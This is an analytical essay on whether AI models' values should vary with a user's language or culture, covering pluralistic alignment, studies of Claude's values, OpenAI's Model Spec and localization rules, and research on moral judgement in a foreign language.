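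One could seek an overlapping consensus separately in each society and have AI follow the principles of justice accepted where it operates. Gabriel finds this appealing and notes that American critics of parole algorithms have already invoked American ideas of fairness. But he argues that it can't be the whole answer, because some oppressive practices have wide support, groups with decent but different principles still come into conflict, and AI may be as hard to divide by country as the internet.

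His argument also fits countries better than languages. A country has courts, elections and laws through which people can accept or contest a principle. The world's Spanish speakers share no such institutions, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to have endorsed a standard.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model could accommodate disagreement. One of them, Overton pluralism, is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable, and requires the model to present every reasonable answer. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population agree with it. The daughter would read the case for and against the letter, and perhaps a suggestion that the doctor ask her father how much he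 wants to know. If the developer draws the range too widely, the model will give weak views the same standing as strong ones. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports training a single small model to answer this way, whereas an earlier system combined the output of several models.

Under steerable pluralism, the model is given an attribute, such as a culture, a moral framework or a value, and answers in a way that faithfully reflects it. The daughter could ask what a Confucian scholar would advise, and then what a hospice nurse would. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes both cultural alignment and personalization as steerable pluralism. Somebody has to decide which attributes to allow, and broad ones such as "Chinese" encourage stereotyped answers.

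Distributional pluralism requires the model to give each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60 percent of that population would write the letter, the model should write it 60 percent of the time. This is useful for simulating a survey, but whether the model writes the daughter's letter would depend on chance. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that the model would repeat common opinions more often even when they are harmful, and that it is unclear which population a general chatbot should match.

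None of the three forms of pluralism requires a model's values to vary with the language. An Overton-pluralistic answer could have the same content in every language. A steerable model needs an attribute to steer toward, but the user can supply it. A model that infers "Chinese values" from the use of Chinese chooses that attribute for the user without asking.

### The culture of a uniform answer

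Defenders of variation also doubt that a uniform standard would be neutral. Bui and colleagues describe a chatbot that advised Indian women on sexual and reproductive health in local languages. When researchers scored its answers with HealthBench, a widely used medical test, it lost marks for dietary advice that didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States and for breastfeeding advice that left out American federal law.

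*Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) looked for a similar bias in Claude, which Anthropic trains partly on a written set of principles called a constitution. Pourdavood chose 55 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about topics such as religion, family and politics, favouring those on which countries disagree most. Pourdavood put each question to Claude Sonnet 4 five times, then rewrote it as a request for advice. A question about homosexuality, for example, became a message from a parent whose son had just come out. Claude received each request once with no country mentioned and once for each of twelve countries, with an opening sentence saying where the user was writing from. A separate run of the same model then placed the advice on the survey's scale.

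Claude's survey answers correlated most strongly with the national averages for Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and least with those for Libya (0.28). The United States ranked fourteenth. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough valid answers, Claude's answer fell outside the range of the 90 national averages. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while national averages ranged from 1.12 to 9.02.

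Naming a country barely changed the advice. The average effect size was 0.108, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small. Pourdavood could compare 545 combinations of question and country with survey data. The position changed in 138 of them, and 60 percent of those changes were toward the named country's average. Claude left the matter to the user's own culture or values in only 3.5 percent of its replies.

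Comparing Claude with national averages makes it look more extreme than it is. A country's average can reach 10 only if everybody there answers 10, so a single Dane who gave that answer would also fall outside the range. Pourdavood acknowledges a related problem with the ends of the scales and notes that divisive questions don't represent all moral advice. A human coder agreed closely with the model's coding of 40 replies, but the coder and the model may share Western assumptions. The study can't separate the influence of the constitution from the influence of the training data. It covered only two models from 2025, Sonnet 4 and the smaller Haiku 4.5, which gave very similar answers. It also varied the country the user named but not the language.

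Even so, these answers are hard to call neutral. A defender of uniformity can admit this and say that the answers are correct, as Piper does about daughters' education. That reply is less convincing for questions such as how equal incomes should be. Claude answered 2 on a ten-point scale where low numbers favour more equality, and every national average was between 4.37 and 9.37. Reasonable people disagree about this question, and it is hard to see why everyone should get Claude's answer.

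### Why language is a poor guide to culture

Even accepting all of this, one can still doubt that a model's values should vary with the language, because countries that share a language can differ in their values. Some twenty countries have Spanish as an official language, and more than twenty have Arabic. Tunisia banned polygamy in 1956, while Saudi Arabia permits it, so there is no single "Arabic view" of polygamy for a model to adopt. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they use language as a proxy for culture. When they adapted American dilemmas for their test, they had reviewers replace Amazon with a company such as Naver or Kakao in the Korean version, but the right replacement for the Spanish version is less obvious.

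Language is also a poor guide to the culture of people who have moved or who write in a second language. The daughter may be in Auckland, and a nurse in Manila may write in English because she uses it at work. Most people who speak English learned it as a second language, so hardly anyone holds "the values of English speakers." *CultureScope* (2025) found that models' performance on questions about Spanish culture differed with the language of the question, especially on topics such as family dynamics and religion.

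*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that models already give culturally different advice on everyday questions depending on the language. Those differences may not bring the models closer to the speakers' values, since *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) cautions that a model can be skilled in a language without fitting the culture of its speakers.

The problem would remain even if every language belonged to one country. Suppose 100 people write in the same language, and 60 think families should decide what a patient hears while 40 think patients should. A model that adopts the majority view fails to match the views of 40 people. Now suppose these people come from two countries and say which one they live in. In the first country, 48 of 60 favour the family. In the second, 12 of 40 do. A model that follows the majority in each country fails to match the views of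 12 people in each, or 24 in total.

| How the model chooses a view | Calculation | People it misfits |
|---|---|---|
| Majority view among the language's speakers | 100 − 60 | 40 |
| View drawn at random in the speakers' proportions | 60 × 0.4 + 40 × 0.6 | 48 |
| Majority view in the user's stated country | 12 + 12 | 24 |
| The user's own view, after asking | | 0, if everyone answers |

A single worldwide answer would not suit either 40 or 60 of these people, so the example is a reason to find out more about the user, not to prefer uniformity over variation by language. The 40 people in the minority may also most need an outside opinion, since a woman who disagrees with her family has a particular reason to consult a chatbot instead of her relatives.

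Matching a user's view isn't always the right aim. Gabriel points out that people have preferences about how others should live, and that people who have had few opportunities may come to expect too little. The daughter's letter concerns her father's life, so the model would learn more by asking what he would want than by asking what she believes about families and patients.

### When a guess is good enough

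Defenders of variation can reply that a model that ignores the language still has to assume something about a user who hasn't explained her circumstances, and it may assume that every user is in the United States. A request in a culture's dominant language may also help the model draw on knowledge specific to that culture, since, as *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) reasons, texts in that language are more likely to contain it.

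Stating the context has drawbacks too. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) found in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* that naming a culture brings out local knowledge that a model may not use when given only the language, but also makes the answers less varied and more stereotyped. They got better results by adjusting the model's internal activity directly. In Pourdavood's test, naming a country had almost no effect, although a fuller description might have done more. In Lee and colleagues' test, each dilemma comes with a fuller description of a character, and the model must judge what is acceptable from that character's perspective. Their method, with further training, raised the scores of three small models by 3.7 points on average. This gain shows that the models became better at applying values described to them, which is a different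 skill from guessing values from a language.

Asking questions has a cost too, because people want answers. Let p be the probability that a guess based on the language is right, L the harm done by a wrong guess, and c the cost of asking. Guessing is better when

(1 − p) × L < c.

In the invented example, p was 82 percent for the father's location. That is good enough for choosing a form of address or a date format, where a mistake does little harm, but not for deciding whether to help keep a dying man from learning his diagnosis. The language is an even weaker guide to what he would want than to where he is.

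Variation based on known context is much easier to defend, because the model can cite what the user told it and the user can correct any misunderstanding. If the daughter hasn't said where her father is, a request in Chinese gives the model a reason to ask whether he is in China. It should then rely on her answer instead of guessing from the language.

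## The case for a fixed core with variation around it

One can accept much of both arguments. A model should refuse in every language to help with a massacre, but it can reasonably open a Korean letter differently from a Spanish one. The middle position fixes commitments like the refusal and lets the rest vary, mainly manner, the choice of examples and the local law that a model describes. Broader versions also allow variation in some judgements on which reasonable people disagree. The overlapping consensus that Gabriel looks for would make a good core, but somebody still has to work out what is in it.

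### Tests for what belongs to the core

A commitment is a candidate for the core if breaking it could do severe or irreversible harm, or would harm someone other than the user, violate a basic right, or leave the user believing something false.

Severity and irreversibility matter because they change how sure a developer needs to be. Let q be the probability that a commitment really does hold everywhere. If it doesn't and the developer fixes it anyway, she imposes it on people who had good reason to reject it, at a cost I. If it does and she lets it vary, someone goes unprotected, at a cost U. Fixing it is the better choice when

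q × U > (1 − q) × I, which is the same as q > I / (I + U).

How confident a developer must be that a value is universal before she fixes it across languages and input channels depends on which mistake would be worse. If wrongly imposing the value would be nine times as bad as leaving someone unprotected, she needs more than 90 percent confidence, but in the reverse case anything above 10 percent is enough. So even a developer with serious doubts about universal morality should make the AI's refusal to explain nerve agents the same everywhere.

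The reasons for the other tests are different. A woman who accepts a risk to herself can reasonably expect advice that fits her own values, but she can't expect the same when the risk is to her father. Basic rights protect people whom the majority around them would overrule. Whether two drugs interact doesn't depend on the language of the question.

None of this removes moral disagreement. Many believers regard blasphemy as a grave harm, and people who disagree about abortion often disagree about whether there is a third party to protect. A developer can respond by fixing only what passes the tests on almost any moral view, which keeps the core small and leaves the hardest questions outside it.

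### Four cases

| Case | Stays the same | May vary |
|---|---|---|
| Forms of politeness | Warnings and corrections still get through | Titles, openings, directness |
| The letter to the father's doctor | What most patients want, and the question of what he would want | Local law and practice, once the model knows where he is |
| Advice to a parent whose son is gay | Concern for the son's safety, and medical facts | Whom it is safe to tell, how to talk to relatives |
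| A disputed political fact | What happened, and who disputes it | How much background the reader needs |

Forms of politeness pass none of the tests, so a model can follow local custom as long as courtesy doesn't swallow a warning.

The diagnosis letter is harder because it concerns a third party, and the stakes for him are high. Both telling him and not telling him can be irreversible, since he can't be untold and he may die without knowing. The tests therefore leave open whether to write the letter. They support telling the daughter, in every language, that most patients want to know and that she could find out what her father would want. She can hold the letter back until Thursday, so a draft that comes with those facts commits her to little.

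One of the users in Pourdavood's test was a parent whose son had just come out. Protecting the son belongs in the core, even though average attitudes toward homosexuality differ so widely between countries that a defender of variation could call the matter contested. He is a third party who could lose his home or worse, and protecting him also passes the tests of severity and basic rights. The core should include the fact that homosexuality is not an illness, too. Advice can still differ by place to keep the son safe, since in a country that punishes gay sex the parent should be careful about whom they tell.

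A model can also help a devout parent stay close to his gay son without taking a position on the theology. Someone who shares Piper's view of right answers would want the model to add that there is nothing wrong with being gay. Whether that statement belongs in the core depends on how much of morality one considers settled, which I / (I + U) can't determine.

One disputed political fact is whether Estonia joined the Soviet Union by consent in 1940, as Russia's government maintains, or was occupied, as Estonia holds. A student who asks about it in Estonian and a classmate who asks in Russian should get the same account of the Soviet troops and the elections that followed, and the same report of who disputes what. The reason is almost entirely accuracy, since a single slanted answer would probably do little harm.

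Except in the case of politeness, part of each reply belongs to the fixed core and part can vary, so a developer can't separate the two with a list of protected topics.

### Harms that only some people recognise

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, a 2024 paper by researchers at the AI company Cohere, draws a related distinction between harms that people recognise around the world and harms specific to a place. Putting the global harms in the core and letting models vary on the local ones would often be a mistake.

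Suppose that speakers of one language have a nickname for an ethnic minority that outsiders would mistake for the name of a vegetable. A user asks for a cheerful rhyme about it to paint on a neighbour's door. A model that writes the rhyme may have the same principle against harassment as it has in English but not know the word. Recognising the harm takes local knowledge, but the principle applies in every language. Treating that principle as a local value would give the neighbour less protection because her harasser used a smaller language.

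Other local harms reflect different norms. Joking about the king is ordinary comedy in Britain but can be a crime in Thailand. The model needs information about where the joke will appear, which the user can provide.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI set out a version of the middle position in February 2026, in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*. Localization "may affect language or tone", but it must not change "the substance or balance of facts presented". Some red lines apply to every deployment, including those that OpenAI arranges with governments. They forbid helping with violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, and they forbid using models to manipulate people or erode their participation in civic life. If a law requires OpenAI to omit something from ChatGPT's answers, each affected answer must state what type of information is missing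 and why, and must mark anything added.

This is narrower than OpenAI's earlier offer. When OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with governments, it promised citizens a ChatGPT "localized in their language and for their culture". In February it still wrote of "reflecting cultural norms and values", but the only localization changes it expressly allows, apart from those the law requires, are to language and tone.

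OpenAI is testing this in Estonia with a localized ChatGPT for students that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. A curriculum affects more than tone because it determines which subjects students cover and for how long. This need not break the rule on facts, since a teacher who spends a month on 1940 can still answer accurately when a student asks for Russia's side. But students mostly ask about what they are studying, so over a school year the curriculum may shape the balance of facts they see more than any single answer does.

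The rules behind the February statement are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. Users and developers can't override the rules at the highest levels, which include the main safety limits. Honesty and objectivity are defaults that change only on explicit instruction. Tone is a weaker default, which a model may adjust in response to hints. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that these defaults differ because truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

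The language of a request is at most a hint about what the user wants. Under these rules, if the daughter wrote in Chinese, the model could address her differently but should give her the same facts about patients' wishes. If she asked what a Confucian scholar would advise, that would be an explicit instruction, so the model could answer from that perspective. OpenAI also wants the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question. It wrote this rule to prevent flattery, but the rule would seem to cover translation as well, since translating a question rephrases it.

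OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red-line principles unchanged and the levels of authority much the same. The 2025 limit on localization is one of those principles, so it appears to have survived. The revision also adds a rule that strengthens it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model should not infer that users want a particular perspective merely from what it thinks they want to hear. That comes close to forbidding a model from assuming that users who write in Chinese want "the Chinese view".

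Other additions have the opposite effect. The model should now use context more and follow relevant social norms, but it is not obvious which norms are relevant to a woman who writes in Chinese from Auckland. Examples could help, but Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new ones several reasons all support the same answer, so they teach little about difficult cases.

### Neutrality instead of variation

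OpenAI mostly asks for neutrality on contested moral questions. Under the 2025 Spec, a model asked "Should euthanasia be legal?" should describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. If asked whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, it should clearly state that these are wrong. If asked about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, it should explain why people value the institution and mention human rights criticism of some rulings, but not add that modern courts ought to replace the jirga.

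So a Dutch speaker and an Arabic speaker who ask about euthanasia should get much the same answer. This is more uniform than the middle position requires. It also leaves a wide range of cases between euthanasia and slavery, including that of the parent with the gay son. OpenAI admits its approach may be controversial because a model may stay neutral on things some people consider morally wrong.

Neutrality also depends on whose opinions are counted. OpenAI wants a model to give views attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support", but acceptance differs from place to place. Suppose a view is held by 80 percent of people in a country of 10 million and 20 percent in a country of 90 million, which is 26 percent of the two populations combined. A model that uses the combined figure will present the smaller country's majority opinion as a minority one, even to people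 who live there. If it uses each country's own figure instead, its balance will vary with the place. Evidence can settle how much attention each view should get on a question about vaccines, but it helps much less with one about euthanasia.

The promises on localization and objectivity apply to ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products. OpenAI encourages outside developers who build on its models to follow them but doesn't require it. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model does so when a user asks for its opinion, even though the user may not know about the instruction. A newspaper or ministry could presumably build a chatbot with a national point of view in the same way, though the red lines would still apply to it.

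### Anthropic's reliance on judgement

Anthropic leaves more to the model. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced a document that replaces an earlier list of standalone principles with an explanation of the reasons for Claude's values, while keeping firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. That document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), contrasts guiding a model through clear rules and decision procedures with guiding it through good judgement and values. The firm rules resemble a fixed core, and Claude has to weigh most other things in context. In its July study, Anthropic left open how much Claude's values should differ between languages.

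Judgement has an advantage in cases that no rule foresees. A model that understands why the son's safety matters can work out that a parent in one country should tell the relatives and a parent in another should tell nobody. But a broad value is harder for an outsider to test. A tester can easily show that a model has broken OpenAI's rule if its two answers about 1940 contain different facts, but when one answer is gentler with the parent than another, it's hard to show that either falls short of good judgement.

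### Can tone change while the substance stays the same?

OpenAI's rule assumes that one can separate tone from substance. Suppose a man asks a chatbot what it thinks of his plan to put his savings into a restaurant. In one language, the chatbot praises his menu and then mentions that the rent is high. In another, it mentions the rent first. Both replies contain the same facts, and neither tells him what to do, but the first may lead him to sign the lease when the second would not.

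Researchers' labels for tone show the same overlap. Anthropic found the most warmth in Claude's Hindi and Arabic answers and the most rigor in its English and Russian ones. *One Model, Many Personalities*, by hilaryan, explains that this warmth includes affirming a person's ideas, while the rigor includes challenging assumptions and asking for evidence. Politeness and humour are matters of manner, but affirming an idea means judging it, and a reply that never asks the man for his sales forecast leaves out something he needed.

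On the other hand, the same bluntness can mean different things in different places. Where people usually soften criticism, a remark that the rent "may deserve some thought" can be a clear warning, and a literal translation of the English warning could sound contemptuous. Changing the tone may then preserve the substance, because readers in each language need to take away the same message.

A researcher could measure this by having people read the reply in their own language and estimate the restaurant's chance of surviving two years. Since some groups may simply be more hopeful about restaurants, others should read only a bare list of the facts. Here are some invented results:

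| Readers | After the list of facts | After the full reply | Effect of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| Russian | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The readers of the full replies differ by 20 points, but half of that difference existed before the chatbot added any tone. A developer should worry about the other 10 points, which comparing the facts in the two replies would never reveal. Such a study needs many readers in each language, so it would suit decisions about money and health better than recipes.

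OpenAI treats some praise as more than a matter of style. In the 2025 Spec, the rule against flattery has the same authority as the rule on objectivity, and a model that reviews someone's work should act as a "firm sounding board". But in the October revision, OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer. Because people often prefer praise, this change makes the rule against flattery more important.

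### Local law

A model can describe a law without sharing the values behind it. If it gives different advice for Auckland and for Nanjing because the laws differ, its values are usually still the same.

Things are different when a law dictates what the model itself may tell people. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI bars localization from overriding its more important rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". That exception could affect answers the Spec requires elsewhere. For example, a model asked about the story of Tiananmen Square should describe the protests and massacre of 1989 and mention that China censors the subject. Talking about the square's architecture and cultural heritage instead counts as a violation.

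If OpenAI offered a localized ChatGPT in a country with a similar censorship law, the exception would let it leave out the massacre as long as it told users that something was missing and why. The omission would change the balance of facts. The notice is still worth having, because without it a user who gets a paragraph about architecture has no reason to look elsewhere. But a government that bans the facts may well ban the notice too, and OpenAI would then have to break its promise, break the law or withdraw the product.

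The red lines limit the exception. They apply to all deployments, so a law that required help with persecution or mass surveillance would not be a reason to provide it. In less extreme cases, the law may now carry more weight than before. Mowshowitz reports that the revised Spec puts more emphasis on applicable laws in explaining what its highest rules are for, and he considers this a bad change.

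### Who draws the line

Someone has to write the core. OpenAI writes in its March account that anyone at the company can propose changes to the Spec, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that staff from a range of departments approve the final version. The company also collects public feedback and has made many changes in response, but employees decide. Pourdavood worries that a model may pick up the culture of the specific group of people who write its constitution. This concern matters most for the core, because users can't change it.

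Governments have a more direct route. OpenAI presents localization as a response to their consistent requests for AI they can build with the company, not just translations. But a government doesn't speak for its dissidents, or for people abroad who use the same language.

Defenders of a core can point out that the developer also imposes its choices under the rival positions. It decides everything if all values must be uniform, and if values follow the language, it still decides whose norms count as the Spanish ones. A small core leaves it with less to impose. OpenAI adds that written rules give people something definite to criticise and prevent it from changing course without anyone noticing. These are good reasons for having a short, public core, but they don't give OpenAI any special right to write it.

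A developer could share that power by asking people in many countries which commitments they accept. As with safety scores, it should look at the lowest approval in any country as well as the average. But approval can't be the only basis for including a commitment in the core. If every country had to agree, a country where most people opposed educating girls could veto the commitment that girls there most need.

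## How bilingual people judge moral dilemmas in a foreign language, and how well the finding replicates

The daughter who can write to a chatbot in English or Chinese may judge her own case differently in each language. Since 2012, psychologists have been testing whether bilingual people decide differently in a language they learned later in life. If they do, a model trying to give the answer this user would give has no single answer to aim for.

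### From disease programmes to the footbridge

Keysar, Hayakawa and An began by studying framing in *The Foreign-Language Effect* (2012), using a problem from Tversky and Kahneman in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other has a one in three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. People tend to choose the certain programme when told how many will live, but this preference shrinks or disappears when they are told how many will die. Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete (2026), in *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions*, report that the wording had less influence on people who read the problem in a foreign language. These readers came closer to Arrow's principle that a choice shouldn't depend on how the options are described, but their choices differed from those of people who read the same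 problem in their native language.

*Decision-making depends on language* (Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues, 2022) has a table of how many people made the biased choice when the problem described deaths. The groups were small. Among English speakers, 15 of 25 made that choice in English and 4 of 26 in French. In another experiment, 17 of 31 did so in English and 10 of 30 in Japanese. The table shows the opposite pattern for Korean speakers, with 6 of 33 making the biased choice in Korean and 12 of 29 in English. Using a foreign language also doesn't protect people from every kind of error. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which it made no difference to gambling biases, and others in which it made people more likely to believe fake news.

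Costa and colleagues turned to moral dilemmas in *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014). In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to save them is to push a man off a footbridge into its path, which kills him. In the switch dilemma, pulling a switch diverts the trolley onto another track, where it kills one person. Psychologists call sacrificing one person to save five the utilitarian choice because it saves more lives, whatever someone's reasons for choosing it. They call dilemmas like the footbridge personal, because they involve killing someone with direct force, and dilemmas like the switch impersonal.

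The participants were university students. In the first experiment, which used only the footbridge dilemma, they had started learning the foreign language at age 14 on average. The second experiment added the switch dilemma and tested native English speakers who had learned Spanish and native Spanish speakers who had learned English. Each person answered in only one language. The table shows how many chose to sacrifice one person.

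| Dilemma and speakers | Native language | Foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, Korean speakers in English | 0 of 40 (0%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Footbridge, English speakers in Spanish | 17 of 61 (28%) | 27 of 61 (44%) |
| Footbridge, English speakers in French | 16 of 53 (30%) | 18 of 54 (33%) |
| Footbridge, Spanish or English speakers in Hebrew | 2 of 18 (11%) | 14 of 18 (78%) |
| Footbridge, second experiment | 32 of 180 (18%) | 79 of 180 (44%) |
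| Switch, second experiment | 147 of 183 (80%) | 146 of 182 (80%) |

These counts come from Del Maschio and colleagues, with two columns swapped to correct an apparent error. As printed, the table would mean that every Korean participant would have pushed the man when reading in Korean, and the effect would be reversed. The error is probably only in the printed table, because Del Maschio and colleagues report finding no small studies with opposite results. The counts for the first experiment also add up to 345 people, while another meta-analysis gives 317, so the first four rows are only a rough guide.

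The switch dilemma helps test whether students simply understood less in the foreign language and guessed. Guessing pulls any percentage toward 50. To move the footbridge result from 18 to 44 percent, about four in five foreign-language readers would have had to guess. The same rate of guessing would have lowered approval of the switch from 80 to about 56 percent, but it stayed at 80.

### Changing the dilemma

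Corey and colleagues (2017) varied the footbridge story in *Our Moral Choices Are Foreign to Us*. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024) describes the versions, and Del Maschio and colleagues give the counts. The percentages below are again the shares of participants who chose the sacrifice.

| Version | Native | Foreign | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
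| Pushing the man, first sample | 19% | 42% | +23 |
| Pushing the man, second sample | 30% | 47% | +17 |
| Pushing the man, third sample | 17% | 32% | +15 |
| Pressing a button instead of pushing | 55% | 67% | +12 |
| Question: "Would you let five people die?" | 41% | 60% | +19 |
| Same question, adding "by not pushing him" | 38% | 43% | +5 |
| The man is disabled, not killed | 38% | 43% | +5 |
| Killing a terrorist's hostage to save five | 29% | 54% | +25 |

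The effect still appears when nobody touches the man with their hands, or when the question draws attention to the five people who would die. It looks much weaker when the question mentions both the five deaths and the push, or when the man survives with a disability. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues count the disability version as showing the effect, but its five-point difference could easily be chance with about 100 people in each language.

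The samples are also too small to show that any particular change to the story removes the effect. The effect was 19 points in one version of the question about letting five people die and 5 points in the other. Only one of these effects is statistically significant, but the 14-point difference between them is not significant (p ≈ 0.16). The contrast with the switch dilemma is better supported because it recurs across studies. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues report that language made a difference in only one of Corey's experiments with the ordinary switch, and that the effect there was weaker than on the footbridge.

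### What the meta-analyses found

*Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) is the largest meta-analysis devoted to the foreign language effect on moral judgement. It combined 97 results from 46 independent samples, 9,672 people in all, and found an effect of g = 0.23 overall and 0.32 for personal dilemmas.

The statistic g is the difference between two groups' average answers, divided by the typical spread of answers within a group, with a small correction for small samples. It suits rating scales better than yes-or-no answers, but one can convert it through the odds. If 20 percent of people push the man in their native language, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A common approximation multiplies the odds by

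odds ratio ≈ e^(1.81 × g).

A g of 0.32 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.79, which raises the odds of pushing to 0.45 and the share who push from 20 to 31 percent. The effect on personal dilemmas is then about 11 percentage points, less than half the 26 points in Costa's second experiment. The same conversion makes other estimates comparable.

| Estimate | Published figure | If 20% push in their native language |
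|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, personal dilemmas | g = 0.32 | 31% in the foreign language |
| Zhu and colleagues, all moral judgements | g = 0.23 | 28% |
| Stankovic and colleagues | odds ratio 1.64 | 29% |
| Del Maschio and colleagues, moral dilemmas and risky choices | odds ratio 1.34 | 25% |

The third row gives a figure from *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022), as reported by Hu and colleagues. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues describe that effect, and the one Circi and colleagues found in a 2021 meta-analysis, as small to moderate, and Del Maschio's as small. Del Maschio's odds ratio of 1.34 corresponds to a g of about 0.16, which is below the conventional threshold for a small effect. It is this low partly because it averages results from the footbridge dilemma with those from switch dilemmas and gambles.

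The meta-analyses disagree about whether the type of dilemma matters. Stankovic and colleagues confirmed the effect in personal dilemmas. Del Maschio and colleagues found no significant difference between personal and impersonal ones, but their estimate of the difference (0.19) was hardly larger than its standard error (0.18), so they could have missed a real one. Zhu and colleagues did find a difference. They conclude that impersonal dilemmas show no effect, although their own table gives g = 0.11 with a 95 percent interval from 0.03 to 0.20. For impersonal dilemmas, g was 0.05 when people answered yes or no, which could be chance, and 0.27 when they used a rating scale. The yes-or-no result matters more for whether verdicts stay the same across languages, because someone who moves from 5 to 6 on a seven-point scale has become more comfortable with diverting the trolley but hasn't changed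 her verdict.

The effect also varies widely between studies. Del Maschio and colleagues calculate a prediction interval, the range in which they expect 95 percent of similar future studies to fall, and it runs from an odds ratio of 0.29 to 6.11. If 20 percent of people push the man in their native language, a new study could find that anywhere from 7 to 60 percent do so in the foreign one. The estimate is also less reliable than it would be with 13,886 separate participants, because the analysis counts people again for each dilemma they judged. For example, it counts the same 60 Croatian speakers of German six times.

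Both datasets also seem to contain errors. Zhu and colleagues list an effect of −0.82 for a Korean study of a dilemma about killing a healthy patient for his organs. By Del Maschio's counts, 1 of 81 people accepted the killing in Korean and 22 of 80 in English, which gives an effect of about the same size in the opposite direction. One wrong sign among 97 results would barely change the average, but it suggests some caution about the average's second decimal place.

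### Which speakers show the effect

An experiment with Swedish speakers shows how much the choice of foreign language can matter. In Del Maschio's counts, 14 percent chose to push the man when they read the dilemma in Swedish and 15 percent when they read it in English. In a parallel comparison, 13 percent chose to push him in Swedish and 31 percent in French. The participants rated their English at 7.6 out of 10 and their French at 4.6. Their weaker French is the obvious explanation, but English is also more closely related to Swedish than French is, which could contribute.

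Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 57 experiments from 11 articles. They converted participants' self-rated proficiency to a common scale and divided the experiments at 70 percent. In the lower-proficiency group, about 85 percent of experiments with personal dilemmas found the effect, as did 90 percent of those with the footbridge dilemma. In the higher-proficiency group, only half did. Around 80 percent of the lower-proficiency experiments with impersonal dilemmas found no effect.

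Stankovic and colleagues also found that people who rated their foreign-language reading more highly were less likely to make the utilitarian choice. Del Maschio and colleagues and Circi and colleagues found no influence of proficiency, but both teams had only the average proficiency of each sample. Most studies rely on self-ratings, which may mean different things to a Dutch student and a Korean one.

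People who learn both languages as small children offer a harder test, since neither language is really foreign to them. *Meanness trumps language* (Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues, 2023) tested 52 students in Mallorca who grew up with Catalan and learned Spanish at two or three. Each judged eight dilemmas in Catalan and eight in Spanish. The students chose to sacrifice someone 46 percent of the time in both languages. The odds ratio was 0.96, with an interval from 0.78 to 1.18, which rules out a shift of more than about six points either way. They did distinguish between types of dilemma, accepting 53 percent of impersonal sacrifices and 39 percent of personal ones. Students who scored higher on meanness, the personality trait in the title, were more willing to sacrifice someone in either language.

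*Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals* (Wong and Ng, 2018) asked 86 students in Singapore who had learned English and Chinese before the age of three to rate their willingness to sacrifice someone in five pairs of stories. Language had no overall effect on their ratings in any pair. But in two pairs, including the trolley stories, the gap between ratings for the personal and impersonal versions was wider in English, the language most of the students used more. The gap also tended to be wider when the tested language was more dominant in a student's life. The balance between two languages may therefore affect moral judgement even in people who learned both in early childhood.

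The largest footbridge sample in Del Maschio's table, from Miozzo and colleagues (2020), doesn't fit the idea that early learning removes the effect. The study compared Italian with Bergamasque, a regional language that the participants had learned in childhood and spoke well. Of the 408 people who heard the dilemma in Italian, 15 percent would push the man, compared with 30 percent of the 452 who heard it in Bergamasque. Flexas and colleagues point out that people use such regional languages mainly at home and among friends, whereas in Mallorca both Catalan and Spanish are used in schools, media and public life. This difference could explain why the two studies disagree, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

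The input channel might matter as well. Del Maschio and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Brouwer in which some Dutch speakers of English heard moral dilemmas and others read them. Among listeners, 35 percent would push the man in the footbridge dilemma when it was in Dutch, and 72 percent when it was in English. Among readers, the shares were 20 and 18 percent. Across all the studies they analyzed, Del Maschio and colleagues found no significant difference between speech and text, but 82 percent of the experiments used text, so they had little speech data for the comparison.

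### Missing results and a registered report

Journals may be more willing to publish a surprising effect than a null result, which would inflate the average effect across published studies. Del Maschio and colleagues included only published, peer-reviewed articles. When they plotted the results, the least precise studies had the largest effects, and imprecise studies with null or opposite results were missing, as one would expect if such studies went unpublished. Egger's test for this pattern was not significant, and Del Maschio and colleagues suggest that real differences between the studies caused the asymmetry. However, the test can miss bias when studies vary as much as these do.

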